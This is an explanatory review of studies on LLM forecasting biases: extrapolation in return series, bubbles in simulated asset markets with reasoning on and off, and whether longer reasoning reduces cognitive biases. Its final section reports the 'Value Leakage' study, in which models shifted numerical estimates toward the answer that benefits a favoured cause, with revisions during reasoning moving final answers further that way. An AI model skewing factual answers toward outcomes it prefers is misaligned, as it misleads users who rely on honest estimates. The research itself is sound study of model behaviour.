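| Model | Reasons before answering | Weight on latest month | Latest three months' share of all twelve weights |
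|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 9.17 | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 10.64 | 59% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 8.94 | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 12.04 | 73% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the latest month about a third more weight than GPT-4o did, although Chen and colleagues describe the weights as very similar across models. Their description does fit o1-preview. Both reasoning models also concentrated more on the recent past than GPT-4o did. Equal weighting of every month would put 25% on the latest three. Older months clearly affected GPT-4o's answers but barely affected those of the reasoning models.

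This result is evidence against the view that reasoning reliably corrects a forecast. A reasoning model could have averaged the twelve returns or recalled that past returns predict little about the next six months, and either step would have lowered the weight on the latest month. The result is not evidence that reasoning caused the concentration on that month, because the four models differ in much more than whether they reason, and the two chat models differ by 13 percentage points. Chen and colleagues also do not report how much the reasoning models wrote, which may have been very little because the question asked for one of three answers.

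### Series with a known persistence

In real markets, it is not entirely clear how much weight recent returns deserve. To remove that doubt, Chen and colleagues simulated sets of twelve monthly returns with seven levels of persistence, from −0.9 to 0.9, and asked GPT-4o the same question about the next six months. At −0.9, a month above the average is usually followed by one below it, while at 0.9 good months tend to come in long runs.

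The weight on the latest return should differ enormously between these series. If the latest return is above average by some amount, the best forecast for the next six months combined is above average by

(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + ρ⁴ + ρ⁵ + ρ⁶) × that amount

The multiplier is about 4.2 when ρ is 0.9, zero when ρ is 0, and −0.2 when ρ is −0.9. GPT-4o's weight on the latest month was 6.6, 6.4 and 5.9 in these three cases, and it stayed between 5.9 and 6.8 throughout. Twelve values are too few to estimate persistence precisely but usually enough to tell a series that zigzags from one that drifts.

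Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o, like people, overreacts more when a series is less persistent. If GPT-4o's weight on recent data is constant, this follows automatically, because the right weight falls as persistence falls. The people Afrouzi and colleagues tested did better than a constant weight would, since the persistence they perceived rose with the true persistence.

This task would be a good test of written reasoning, because a rough estimate of ρ would greatly change the answer. But Chen and colleagues ran these series only on GPT-4o, without the step-by-step instruction.

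### Why some larger models did better

Bini and colleagues got a more favourable result when they repeated Afrouzi and colleagues' experiment with six models. They simulated 100 series at each of six levels of persistence, showed each model a chart of 40 past values and asked for the next two. They then added one new value to the chart and asked again, for five rounds in all, keeping the earlier rounds in the conversation. For forecasts one period ahead, the perceived persistence of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro was close to the truth at every level. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Bini and colleagues class as smaller versions, overestimated persistence, most of all when the true value was low.

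The two studies agree on GPT-4o. They seem to conflict because Chen and colleagues found extrapolation in every model they tried and Bini and colleagues did not. None of the three accurate models is a reasoning model, so a model can forecast a simple series well without having learned to write a long reasoning trace first.

Model size explains part of the difference, since the larger model in each of the three families was more accurate. Bini and colleagues found the same on ten textbook questions about beliefs, where Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five. The forecasting result is more convincing because models may have read the answers to textbook questions during training but cannot have seen freshly simulated series. Size does not explain everything, however, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later and more capable model than Gemini 1.5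 Pro, gave the latest month the most weight of the four models that answered the market question.

Charts might also matter. Chen and colleagues repeated the stock-ranking contests with price charts in place of numbers, and the coefficient on GPT-4o's latest week fell from 38.8 to 6.3. The previous week counted for 80% as much as the latest one, up from 8% with numbers. A chart shows the whole path at once, which may make it harder to pick out the last entry. But past returns explained only 2% of the variation in the rankings, down from 35%, so GPT-4o may mostly have been reading the charts badly. In the study by Bini and colleagues, GPT-4o still put too much weight on recent data when it was given charts. Nobody in these studies gave the three accurate models the same series as numbers, so the charts may have helped them.

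A less likely explanation is that the accurate models had more information about the process. The basic instructions described the series in the same words that people had seen. In another version, Bini and colleagues told the models that the series was a fixed and stationary AR(1) and gave its equation, with a ρ between 0 and 1. The larger models then overestimated persistence, although similar information had made no difference to people. Bini and colleagues again suggest information overload. Alternatively, the stated range may have drawn the models towards a value in the middle, which would be too high for the least persistent series.

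The larger models also showed the bias when they forecast five periods ahead, which is closer to the six-month question about the market. But at this distance, a large gap in perceived persistence can come from forecasts that are nearly right, because Bini and colleagues calculate perceived persistence as the fifth root of the forecast's response to the latest value. For example, in the series with an average of 100, a persistence of 0.2 and a latest value of 110, the best forecast five periods ahead is 100.003. A forecast of 100.5 is off by only half a point, but its response is 0.05, and the fifth root of that gives a perceived persistence of 0.55 rather than the true 0.2.

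The most important difference is probably the type of question. Bini and colleagues asked for a number, and a model that expects a little persistence can give a number slightly above the average. When a model has to rank items or choose between up, level and down, the same slight expectation is enough to determine the whole answer. A model could therefore forecast an AR(1) series almost perfectly and still copy last week's ranking of ten stocks, because it expects a little continuation where there is a little reversal. Testing this would require asking one model both kinds of question about the same data.

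### Retraining Qwen3-32B

Gao and colleagues asked for numerical forecasts and still found strong overreaction. They gave Qwen3-32B a text list of 40 past values from a simulated series and asked it to predict the next two changes. They then retrained the model on about 30,000 examples in which the answer was the best possible forecast, and tested it on new series. The retraining adjusted the equivalent of less than 1% of the model's parameters and cost a few hundred dollars.

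As before, a negative slope b indicates overreaction. The table also gives the spread (standard deviation) of the one-period-ahead forecasts. The last column gives the spread that perfect forecasts would have, calculated from the process.

| True persistence ρ | b, original model | b, with warning | b, retrained | Spread, original | Spread, retrained | Spread, best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
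| 0 | −0.456 | −0.438 | −0.073 | 18.9 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.344 | −0.059 | 21.1 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.286 | −0.068 | 21.3 | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.224 | −0.045 | 24.9 | 14.8 | 15.0 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.155 | −0.003 | 34.5 | 25.9 | 26.7 |
| 1 | −0.260 | −0.150 | −0.027 | – | – | – |

The original model overreacted at every level of persistence. Its forecasts varied about as much as the series itself, as they would if it had mostly repeated the latest value. The wording of the question may have encouraged this. Gao and colleagues asked for changes because people seem to start from the latest value and adjust. But a model that always answered "no change" would have a slope of −0.5 at ρ = 0, close to the −0.456 they found. Asking for the next value, as Afrouzi and colleagues did, might have produced less overreaction.

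Repeating the latest value does not fully explain Qwen3-32B's forecasts, however. In a random walk, predicting no change is correct and gives a slope of zero, but the model's slope was −0.260. It must therefore have predicted changes there, either by following the trend or in some less systematic way.

The one-paragraph warning in the table defines extrapolation bias and tells the model to avoid it. It halved the slope at ρ = 0.8 but hardly changed it at ρ = 0, where extrapolation does the most harm. Telling the model that it was "a sophisticated rational investor" barely changed any of the slopes.

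After retraining, none of the slopes differed significantly from zero, and the spread of the forecasts came close to the ideal in most rows. But a slope can be insignificant even when the forecasts have large errors. In a purely random series with an average of zero, the best forecast is always zero, yet the retrained model's forecasts two periods ahead had a median of 10. Random errors in these earlier forecasts make the revisions larger without making the later forecasts worse, which pulls the slope towards zero. The fall in the spread from 18.9 to 4.0 is better evidence that the retraining worked, at least for forecasts of the next period.

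Gao and colleagues repeated the exercise with monthly returns of S&P 500 companies from 2016 to 2024. Here the model gave a percentage, so the coefficient shows how much of the latest return carried over into its forecast.

| Version of Qwen3-32B | Coefficient on latest monthly return |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.394 |
| Told to be a rational investor | 0.430 |
| Warned about extrapolation | 0.234 |
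| Retrained on actual returns, 2001–2011 | −0.120 |
| Actual returns, 2016–2024 | −0.048 |

The original model predicted that about 39% of an unusually good month would carry over to the next, but such months were followed by slightly worse ones. The warning reduced that share by about two-fifths. Retraining brought the response to recent returns much closer to the truth but overshot, and the retrained model predicted more than twice the reversal that occurred. Retraining also made the forecasts too optimistic, raising their average from 1.1% a month, which matched the actual average, to 2.9%.

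### What the retraining shows about reasoning

Qwen3-32B can answer with or without a reasoning trace, and Gao and colleagues do not state which mode they used. The model's developer, Qwen, states in its documentation that thinking is on by default, and advises against greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable next token) in that mode. Gao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, which amounts to greedy decoding. They may have turned thinking off, or left it on and not followed the advice.

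If thinking was on, a reasoning model extrapolated strongly even though it had every value it needed to calculate the average. That would be some of the best evidence against the correction view, although the temperature setting might have made the reasoning worse. If thinking was off, the slopes describe only the model's immediate answers.

The successful retraining is compatible with both. The examples paired each series with a forecast, with no worked steps, and nothing in the prompt revealed ρ. If the retrained model also answered with only a forecast, it was estimating persistence from the 40 values without written reasoning. In that case, a good forecast does not require written reasoning, and the original model's problem was that it had not learned to use the values this way, rather than that it lacked room to calculate.

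The original model might still have reached similar forecasts by reasoning through the calculation in writing. It is also unclear whether the retrained model learned anything general about extrapolation. Its training series had the same six levels of persistence as the test series, and Gao and colleagues retrained it separately for share prices. It may have learned only how to forecast one family of series, which a model that reasons well would not need to learn in advance.

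It would be easy to compare answers with and without reasoning using the same model weights, because Qwen3-32B's thinking mode can be turned on or off. Researchers would need to ask the model for the next value instead of the change, and check that the reasoning traces contain a calculation.

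## Reasoning switched on and off in simulated asset markets

Saxena and colleagues made this comparison with Qwen3-14B, a smaller relative of Qwen3-32B. Six copies of the model set the price in a simulated market by forecasting it, rather than being given a finished series. The copies drove the price far above the asset's worth in every market with reasoning on and in none with reasoning off.

### A market that runs on forecasts

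The market copies a 2008 experiment with human participants by Cars Hommes and colleagues. Six participants each advise a pension fund by forecasting one asset's price over 50 periods. Higher forecasts lead the funds to buy more, which raises the price. Participants know the average dividend and the interest rate, so they can calculate the asset's fundamental value of 60, the price its dividends justify. They don't know the formula that sets the price, how many others are forecasting or what they expect.

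The price formula given earlier adds 3 to the average forecast and divides by 1.05. If all six participants forecast 70, the price is 73/1.05 = 69.5. Their forecast is ten points above the fundamental value of 60 but misses the price by only half a point, so it is nearly self-fulfilling. Each participant earns 1,294 points while they all stay at 70, compared with 1,300 for a perfect forecast. A shared forecast exceeds the resulting price by only 1/21 of its distance from 60, so the pull back towards 60 is weak at first. Everyone could keep forecasting the same value, up to about 207, and still earn something.

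Participants also have to forecast two periods ahead. When they forecast the price in period 8, they have seen prices only up to period 6, and their forecasts set the price in period 7. So if they expect the price to rise over two periods, most of that rise happens in one.

The software rejects forecasts above 1,000, so the price can't exceed about 955. Participants discover this limit only if they try a higher forecast. Saxena and colleagues count a bubble when the price stays above 300 for at least three periods in a row. By this measure, the human participants in 2008 formed bubbles in five of six markets.

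### Qwen3-14B with and without a trace

Qwen3-14B formed a bubble in all 20 markets with reasoning on and in none of 40 with reasoning off. The model weights, instructions and price formula were the same in both conditions. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because even if the model formed bubbles in a tenth of markets without reasoning, 40 in a row without one would happen less than 2% of the time. Saxena and colleagues also varied the randomness of the answers and how many of its own earlier answers each copy could see. With reasoning on, 56 of 58 markets across all these settings had a bubble.

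This is strong evidence that reasoning changes a model's habits, and it contradicts the view that reasoning reliably corrects them. But Qwen3-14B still wrote a short justification before its forecast with reasoning off, because all the models had to answer in a format with one field for their reasoning followed by another for the forecast. Turning reasoning on added a long trace before the justification. The experiment therefore measures what the trace adds to a brief explanation, and it can't show how the model would have forecast with no written reasoning.

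Qwen3-14B's forecasts were still not good with reasoning off. Saxena and colleagues regressed the actual prices on each copy's forecasts. Unbiased forecasts should give an intercept of zero and a slope of one, and they could reject this for 90% of the copies with reasoning off and 75% with reasoning on. The rate may be lower with reasoning on only because bias is harder to detect when prices swing as wildly as they do in a bubble.

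To find out what might be driving the bubbles, Saxena and colleagues left reasoning off and changed the prompt, telling Qwen3-14B to think step by step, extrapolate observed trends, and pay particular attention to higher-order trends, for example by fitting a quadratic or exponential curve. This produced bubbles in 21 of 40 markets. Bubbles can therefore form without a reasoning trace, and fitting curves is probably part of what the model does when reasoning is on.

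The new prompt changed several things at once, though. The instruction to extrapolate might have produced the effect even without the encouragement to use non-linear methods. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez Lira reports that models follow their trading instructions even when this loses them money. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have had effects besides encouraging non-linear methods. A second prompt that asked for straight-line extrapolation would have helped to separate these effects.

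### How a small difference becomes a bubble

To compare how strongly different models extrapolate, Saxena and colleagues gave each one the same six prices (53.65, 55.18, 57.52, 60.47, 63.49 and 67.47) and asked for the price two periods after the last. Adding the latest increase of 3.98 twice gives 75.4, and applying the latest growth rate of 6.3% twice gives 76.2.

A gap of 0.8 can matter in the market because the forecasts determine the next price, which then becomes the basis for the next forecasts. In a fixed series, it would hardly matter. The table shows the prices the formula gives if all six participants follow the same rule from this point on. The most cautious rule adds the latest step only once, which gives a first forecast of 71.5.

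| Period | Latest step, added once | Latest step, added twice | Latest growth rate, applied twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70.9 | 74.7 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 73.7 | 87.8 | 92.6 |
| 9 | 75.6 | 111.3 | 135.9 |
| 10 | 76.8 | 153.7 | 281.4 |
| 11 | 77.0 | 230.1 | 955.2 |

If participants repeat the growth rate, the price reaches the ceiling in period 11. If they add the step twice, it gets there in period 14, so even straight-line extrapolation can produce a bubble. With the cautious rule, the price peaks at 77 and then falls. If everyone adds a fixed multiple of the latest step to the latest price, the price settles at 60 when the multiple is below 1.05 and never settles when it is higher.

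A market can therefore be full of trend-followers and still have no bubble, if they extrapolate slightly too little to start one. That may be true of Qwen3-14B with reasoning off, since most of its copies made biased forecasts. Even a moderate change in how far each copy extrapolated could have produced the contrast between 20 out of 20 and none out of 40.

The table also shows that a bubble can form without overreaction. Participants who add the step twice forecast 75.4 for period 8, but the price is 87.8. They are extrapolating, but until the price approaches its ceiling, their forecasts are too low for the process they jointly create, so this is not heuristic extrapolation. They still do badly as a group, because each would earn the full 1,300 points every period if they all forecast 60.

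The safest conclusion is that reasoning made Qwen3-14B project trends more aggressively. It is still unclear whether reasoning also moved the forecasts further from the best available ones. Researchers could settle this by having the model forecast a fixed series that its forecasts can't influence.

### The other fourteen models

Saxena and colleagues ran 188 markets in which all six participants were copies of the same model. The table shows their measure of overpricing converted into an average price, and its last column gives the share of copies whose forecasts were detectably biased.

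| Model | Reasoning model | Markets with a bubble | Average price | Biased copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Yes | 6 of 6 | 430 | 83% |
| OLMO-Think | Yes | 17 of 17 | 425 | 95% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 20 of 20 | 255 | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 6 of 15 | 187 | 40% |
| o3 | Yes | 6 of 6 | 145 | 22% |
| GPT-4o Mini | No | 0 of 6 | 76 | 100% |
| OLMO-Instruct | No | 0 of 20 | 68 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0 of 20 | 65 | 98% |
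| R1-Qwen | Yes | 0 of 17 | 65 | 79% |
| R1-Llama | Yes | 0 of 19 | 61 | 87% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Yes | 0 of 6 | 61 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 0 of 6 | 60 | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 0 of 6 | 60 | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0 of 6 | 60 | 81% |
| Gemma | No | 0 of 18 | 58 | 94% |

The two OLMO models come closest to repeating the Qwen3-14B result. Both have 7 billion parameters and come from the research institute Ai2, which trained one to reason at length and the other to answer directly. The reasoning model always formed bubbles, while the other never did. But their weights differ, so other differences in training could be responsible.

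All five models that formed bubbles are reasoning models, but so are five of the ten that did not. If reasoning made no difference, all five models that formed bubbles would be reasoning models about 8% of the time. Several of the models are closely related, which weakens the evidence further. The case that reasoning causes bubbles depends mainly on Qwen3-14B.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made R1-Qwen and R1-Llama by training existing models on the output of its reasoning model R1, so that they imitate its traces. A long trace isn't enough to cause a bubble, since these two models' prices stayed close to 60, though most of their forecasts were biased. GPT-5 Mini and the two Gemini models reached about the same price by forecasting the fundamental value, and Gemini 3 Flash forecast exactly 60 every time.

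Saxena and colleagues also tested whether the bubbles were speculative or rational. In a rational bubble, the price's distance from the asset's fundamental value grows at the interest rate, here 5% a period. That gain makes up for the low dividend, so holding the asset remains as attractive as holding cash. The test detected faster growth than this in nearly all of Qwen3-14B's bubbles but in only one of o3's six. o3's other five bubbles also seem to have grown too fast to be rational. They took about eight periods to climb from near 60 to a peak above 300, while at 5% a period the distance from 60 would grow by only about half in that time. The test probably had too few periods to detect the difference.

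### Middling ability and bold forecasts

Saxena and colleagues attribute these differences to two properties of a model, ability and boldness. They measure ability as the model's average score on three tests of mathematics, science and programming, and boldness as its average forecast for the six-price series above. They suggest that weak models don't extrapolate in sophisticated enough ways to start a bubble, and that strong models identify the fundamental value and forecast it, even if they extrapolate the six-price series boldly. Bubbles come from models of intermediate ability that are also bold.

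Results from fifteen models suggest this account but are too limited to establish it. Saxena and colleagues fitted it to the same models they used to develop it, and two measures with freely chosen boundaries will often separate five cases from ten. Running a model 20 times shows how consistent it is but doesn't increase the number of models compared. Boldness also nearly restates the result, since a model that forecasts high prices from a rising series will tend to produce high prices in a market. The claim about ability is more informative, because mathematics test scores could have been unrelated to bubbles.

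If the account is right, reasoning should have opposite effects on different models. Turning it on probably raises Qwen3-14B's score on the three tests, which would move it from the weak group to the middle one. A model in the middle group without reasoning might move to the strong group with it and stop forming bubbles. Gemini 2.5 Flash would be a good model for testing this, since users can also turn off its reasoning.

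The link between bubbles and non-linear justifications offers some further support. Saxena and colleagues had the model Gemma label each justification for clear use of non-linear extrapolation and for anchoring the forecast to a fundamental value. They used only the part of each market up to the first peak or period 12, so that the ceiling on forecasts would not distort the results. They checked the labels against human labels for 200 justifications. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.70 for non-linear extrapolation and 0.91 for the fundamental value. With GPT-5 Mini as the second judge, it fell to 0.59 and 0.75. The labels for non-linear extrapolation are therefore usable but noisy.

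GPT-4.1 was the exception, because it never formed a bubble even though its justifications were often non-linear and seldom mentioned a fundamental value. According to Saxena and colleagues, it toned down its forecasts after describing non-linear methods, so they rose in roughly a straight line and the pull towards 60 outweighed the upward trend. A slightly smaller increase in forecasts can be enough to prevent a bubble in such a market, so a model's final forecast matters more than the method it describes.

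### Strong models among trend-followers

The strong models forecast 60 when every other participant was a copy of the same model. To test how they would forecast alongside a different model, Saxena and colleagues put one Gemini 3 Flash or one GPT-5 Mini in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both forecast the fundamental value at first and later followed the trend.

Switching was rational because a lone participant who keeps forecasting 60 among trend-followers earns nothing. Both models detected that their early forecasts were unprofitable.

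| Sixth participant | Periods from start to peak | Periods for the price to halve after the peak | Points per period, sixth participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sixth Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 8.6 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1 | 5.9 | 535.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 9.2 | 9.2 | 320.1 |

Gemini 3 Flash earned more because it tried to work out how the other participants were forecasting and based its own forecast on that. This made the bubbles sharper. GPT-5 Mini mixed the fundamental value with the trend for longer before following the trend alone, which slowed the rise in prices and lowered its earnings. It earned less than the Qwen3-14B copies in the same market, which averaged 405.8 points. Switching to trend-following was reasonable, but neither model came near the 1,300 points that a perfect forecast earns, so their forecasts were still often well off.

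This complicates any test of whether reasoning reduces extrapolation, because a capable model's forecasts among trend-followers can look like those of a model that extends any rising series. The difference appears only when the other market participants change and the capable model's forecasts return to 60.

Saxena and colleagues also ran 50 markets with six different models. Only two of the six, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think, had formed bubbles when trading with copies of themselves. Bubbles still appeared in about half of the mixed markets, sometimes after 25 calm periods. If Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, which were also among the six, had both kept forecasting 60, the price could not have risen much above 650. In some markets it rose well above that, so at least one of them must have forecast more than 60.

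### Whether the models remembered the experiment

The human experiment appeared in 2008, so the models' training data may include it. To check, Saxena and colleagues searched the justifications for words that would suggest a model recognised the experiment. They also showed each model the instructions and asked it to name the experiment, its main result and the approximate height of the bubbles. o3, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 identified the experiment, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave only the main result. None of them reported that prices had come close to 1,000, and most guesses were between 100 and 300. The smaller models, including Qwen3-14B, showed no sign of recognising the experiment.

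Memory of the study is therefore unlikely to explain the effect of switching reasoning on. It is harder to rule out for the strong models, because all three that settled at or near 60 showed some knowledge of the study. But o3 and GPT-4.1 also showed knowledge of it, and bubbles formed in every o3 market while GPT-4.1 made biased forecasts. This knowledge was therefore not enough to produce rational forecasts. A model that copied the published result would also have produced bubbles, as the human participants did.

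Memory did help in one case. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes referred to the price formula, which was not in its instructions. It may therefore have succeeded against the Qwen3-14B copies partly because it had information they lacked, and partly because it reasoned better about what they would do. o3 used the word "laboratory" 311 times in its 1,800 justifications, usually when arguing about how to earn the most points. Some of its forecasts may reflect what it expected participants in a laboratory experiment to do, rather than a habit of extending trends.

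### Markets where traders can sell

In other experiments, models buy and sell the asset instead of only forecasting its price. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) gave each of 20 copies of one model 100 units of cash and four shares, and let them trade for 30 rounds. Each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and cash earned 5%, so a share's fundamental value was the average dividend divided by the interest rate, or 0.7/0.05 = 14. The researchers told the models that every share would convert to 14 units of cash at the end.

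The typical distance of the price from 14, calculated as the square root of Henning and colleagues' measure of mispricing, was 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.9 for GPT-4o, compared with 4.2 for Grok-2, 5.1 for GPT-3.5 and 20.7 for the average price in 19 human markets. Grok-2 produced a small bubble and crash, while GPT-3.5 pushed the price steadily upwards without a crash. When the researchers mixed six models in the same market, one of three runs had a bubble, which peaked lower than in the human markets.

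These results don't contradict the Qwen3-14B experiment, because none of the six models is a reasoning model, but they don't support it much either. All the agents wrote down plans and insights before placing orders, and Henning and colleagues did not run a version without this step, so the stable prices may reflect the written plans, the models themselves or the design of the market. A trader in Henning and colleagues' market who thinks the price is too high can sell shares and earn interest on the cash, whereas a forecaster in Saxena and colleagues' market gains nothing from knowing this. Still, people formed large bubbles in both kinds of market, so being able to sell doesn't guarantee stability.

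Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran almost the same trading market for 20 rounds with 14 models. On average, the price rose above 14 and then fell back, but results varied widely by model. The price was typically 0.03 away from 14 with DeepSeek V3 and more than 10 away with both GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.1 70B. With Llama 3.3 70B, a newer version of the same size, it was only 0.2 away. GPT-4o Mini had formed no bubbles in the forecasting market, so a model's tendency to form them depends on the market as well as the model. Its result in this market also shows that a model without a reasoning trace can produce severe mispricing.

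Ouyang and Sui also asked the traders for forecasts. A 10% rise in the latest period raised the forecast return by 1.2 percentage points for the current period and by 6.1 points for the next ten periods combined. The traders evidently forecast that the trend would fade, since 1.2 points in each of ten periods would have added up to about 12 points, although Ouyang and Sui describe the 6.1-point figure as an amplification of the trend. Some extrapolation may have been justified, because an excess of buy orders in one period predicted a higher price in the next.

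The traders often seemed to identify the asset as overpriced. Ouyang and Sui had a DeepSeek model score the traders' written plans and insights for 20 kinds of reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1. When the price was above 14, the insights scored 0.21 higher than at other times for buying an overvalued asset to resell it, and 0.18 higher for following momentum. Prompts that encouraged this kind of thinking enlarged the bubbles, and prompts that directed all traders to the fundamental value shrank them. The second result is less impressive because those prompts nearly told the traders the right price.

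Other market experiments suggest that models can be steadier than people, at least when they don't reason at length. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 moved towards the equilibrium price, though more slowly in markets where high forecasts raised the price than in markets where they lowered it. Lee (2026) found that AI traders herd less than people do.

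Saxena and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ji Wang, Yongxin Xu and Leping Zhang in which recent reasoning models traded on fundamental value, as GPT-5 Mini and the Gemini models did when trading with copies of themselves. Ouyang and Sui cite a 2026 experiment by Álvaro Cartea and colleagues in which models played a game about buying into a bubble. Higher reasoning effort reduced speculation in that game but did not eliminate it, whereas switching on reasoning had the opposite effect on Qwen3-14B.

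## Whether longer reasoning means less bias

Switching reasoning on made Qwen3-14B form bubbles, but comparing reasoning on with reasoning off can't show the effect of longer reasoning. Kraishan tested the correction view's prediction that bias shrinks as reasoning gets longer, using six biases that people show in everyday decisions.

### Six biases and four limits

Kraishan took 30 short management scenarios from an existing benchmark, five for each of six biases. Two of the biases are anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself, and framing, in which people choose differently when the same options are presented as gains or losses. The other four are loss aversion, escalation of commitment (sticking with a failing plan because of past investment), availability (judging events by how easily they come to mind) and confirmation bias.

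Each scenario has a control version and a version with the manipulation, and the model answers by picking one of 7 or 11 numbered options. The bias score is

s = k · (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

Here μ_T and μ_C are the average options chosen with and without the manipulation, over ten runs each, and n is the number of options. The sign k makes s positive when the answer moves in the same direction as people's answers do. For example, if an irrelevant number raises the average answer on an 11-point scale from 5 to 6.6, the score s is 0.16.

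The seven models were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning relative DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3. Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens and made 12,350 calls in all.

The reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts. Their average score, ignoring the direction of the shift, was 0.031 higher (p = .157), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to +0.074, and it was higher in all four model families. In the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families, the scores without reasoning were between 0.24 and 0.29, so reasoning probably removed no more than a small part of the bias.

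It is much less certain that reasoning made the models more biased. Because the score ignores direction, random variation can only raise it. On an 11-point scale, an unbiased model whose answers typically varied by one option from run to run would score about 0.04. Reasoning could therefore raise the score just by making answers more variable.

Only anchoring went in the human direction, averaging +0.163. Framing was reliably reversed, at −0.336. Loss aversion was also reversed on average, at −0.586, but results varied widely across its five scenarios. Kraishan notes that a model choosing by expected value would produce this pattern on the loss-aversion questions. If that is the cause, the score counts some rational answers as biased.

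### Requested and actual reasoning

The limits did not do what they appeared to do. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens the models actually wrote.

| Requested limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

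Claude stayed within its limits and always used far fewer tokens than the larger ones allowed. The service that relayed requests to GPT-5.1 converted each limit into an effort level, and the model used about 117 tokens at all three positive limits. The limits did not constrain DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3, which still reasoned at a limit of zero and exceeded the 1,024-token limit in 79% and 52% of calls, respectively. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that similarly keep reasoning after being told to answer directly.

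GPT-5.1 did not reason any longer when the requested limit was eight times higher, so plotting its bias against that limit could have suggested that eight times as much reasoning made no difference. Kraishan therefore related bias to the number of tokens each model actually wrote, on a scale where each doubling counts equally. None of the four reasoning models became reliably less biased as it reasoned longer. GPT-5.1's score rose by 0.008 per doubling (p = .018), but Kraishan notes that this in effect compares reasoning on with reasoning off.

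Much the same is true of Claude, for which the increase from 0 to 437 tokens counts as almost nine doublings on this scale and the increase from 437 to 620 counts as half of one. The results for Claude and GPT-5.1 are therefore good evidence about the effect of switching reasoning on, but weak evidence about the effect of making it longer.

The other two models always reasoned, but their estimates are imprecise. In one estimate, Qwen3's score fell by 0.066 with each doubling of reasoning length. That is more than a fifth of its average score, but it was not statistically significant, and a second method gave a slope in the opposite direction. Longer reasoning could therefore still reduce Qwen3's bias substantially.

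Changing the instructions looked more promising than raising the limit. When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring fell in all five scenarios. The average drop was only 0.015, less than a tenth of the bias, and with five scenarios it was not quite significant (p = .057). Similarly, people overreacted less when Afrouzi and colleagues made them click on an older value. Both interventions redirected attention without asking for longer thought.

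None of the six biases is extrapolation. Anchoring is the closest, because a forecaster may also start from a prominent number, the latest value. But an anchor contains no useful information, while the latest value of a series usually does, so the forecaster has to decide how much weight to give it. A model can calculate that weight from 40 past values. The scenarios don't allow such a calculation, so reasoning might help more with a series than it did here.

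Each scenario was also a single decision, with no later outcome to reveal a mistake. Five scenarios per bias were enough to detect only a large or very consistent effect. The reasoning was short as well, with no model averaging more than about 3,400 tokens on any scenario and GPT-5.1 writing roughly a paragraph.

Reasoning may also help with one bias but not others. Kraishan cites a 2025 study by Knipper and colleagues of eight biases, in which DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, resisted framing better than other models but had no comparable advantage on the other biases.

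### Why long traces can look less biased

Because DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did not follow their limits, the differences in how long they reasoned came mostly from the models and the scenarios. Whatever made a model write more in one case may also have changed its answer, so a link between length and bias is not evidence that length affected bias.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found a clear case of this. They asked models for quantities that are hard to look up, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt added that the user had a bet with a friend and would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold, and to a bad cause if it was not. Another version swapped the two causes. The threshold was the model's own median answer when there was no bet, so a model that ignored the bet would land on the good side half the time. Their measure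 is

bias = 2 × (share of answers on the good side − 0.5)

It was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.16 for GPT-5.6.

Betley and colleagues then sorted each model's answers into five equal groups by trace length. In most models, answers with longer traces were less biased. In Claude Opus 4.7, this pattern held within eight of the nine questions, so the mix of questions does not explain it.

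The first estimate explains much of the link between reasoning length and bias. Most models reasoned longer and tried more estimates when their first one fell on the bad side. Claude Opus 4.8 finished on the good side 92% of the time when it started there and 48% of the time when it started on the bad side.

Suppose all the short traces had started on the good side and all the long ones on the bad side. With 8% of the short traces crossing to the bad side and 48% of the long ones crossing to the good side, the bias would be 0.84 for the short traces and −0.04 for the long ones. The long traces would look unbiased even though they contained most of the revisions in the favoured direction.

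Betley and colleagues found that, in every model, the first estimate in a reasoning trace was less biased than the final answer. In Claude Opus 4.7, the typical gap between estimates under the two versions of the bet widened from 8% of the threshold at the start of the trace to 24% at the end.

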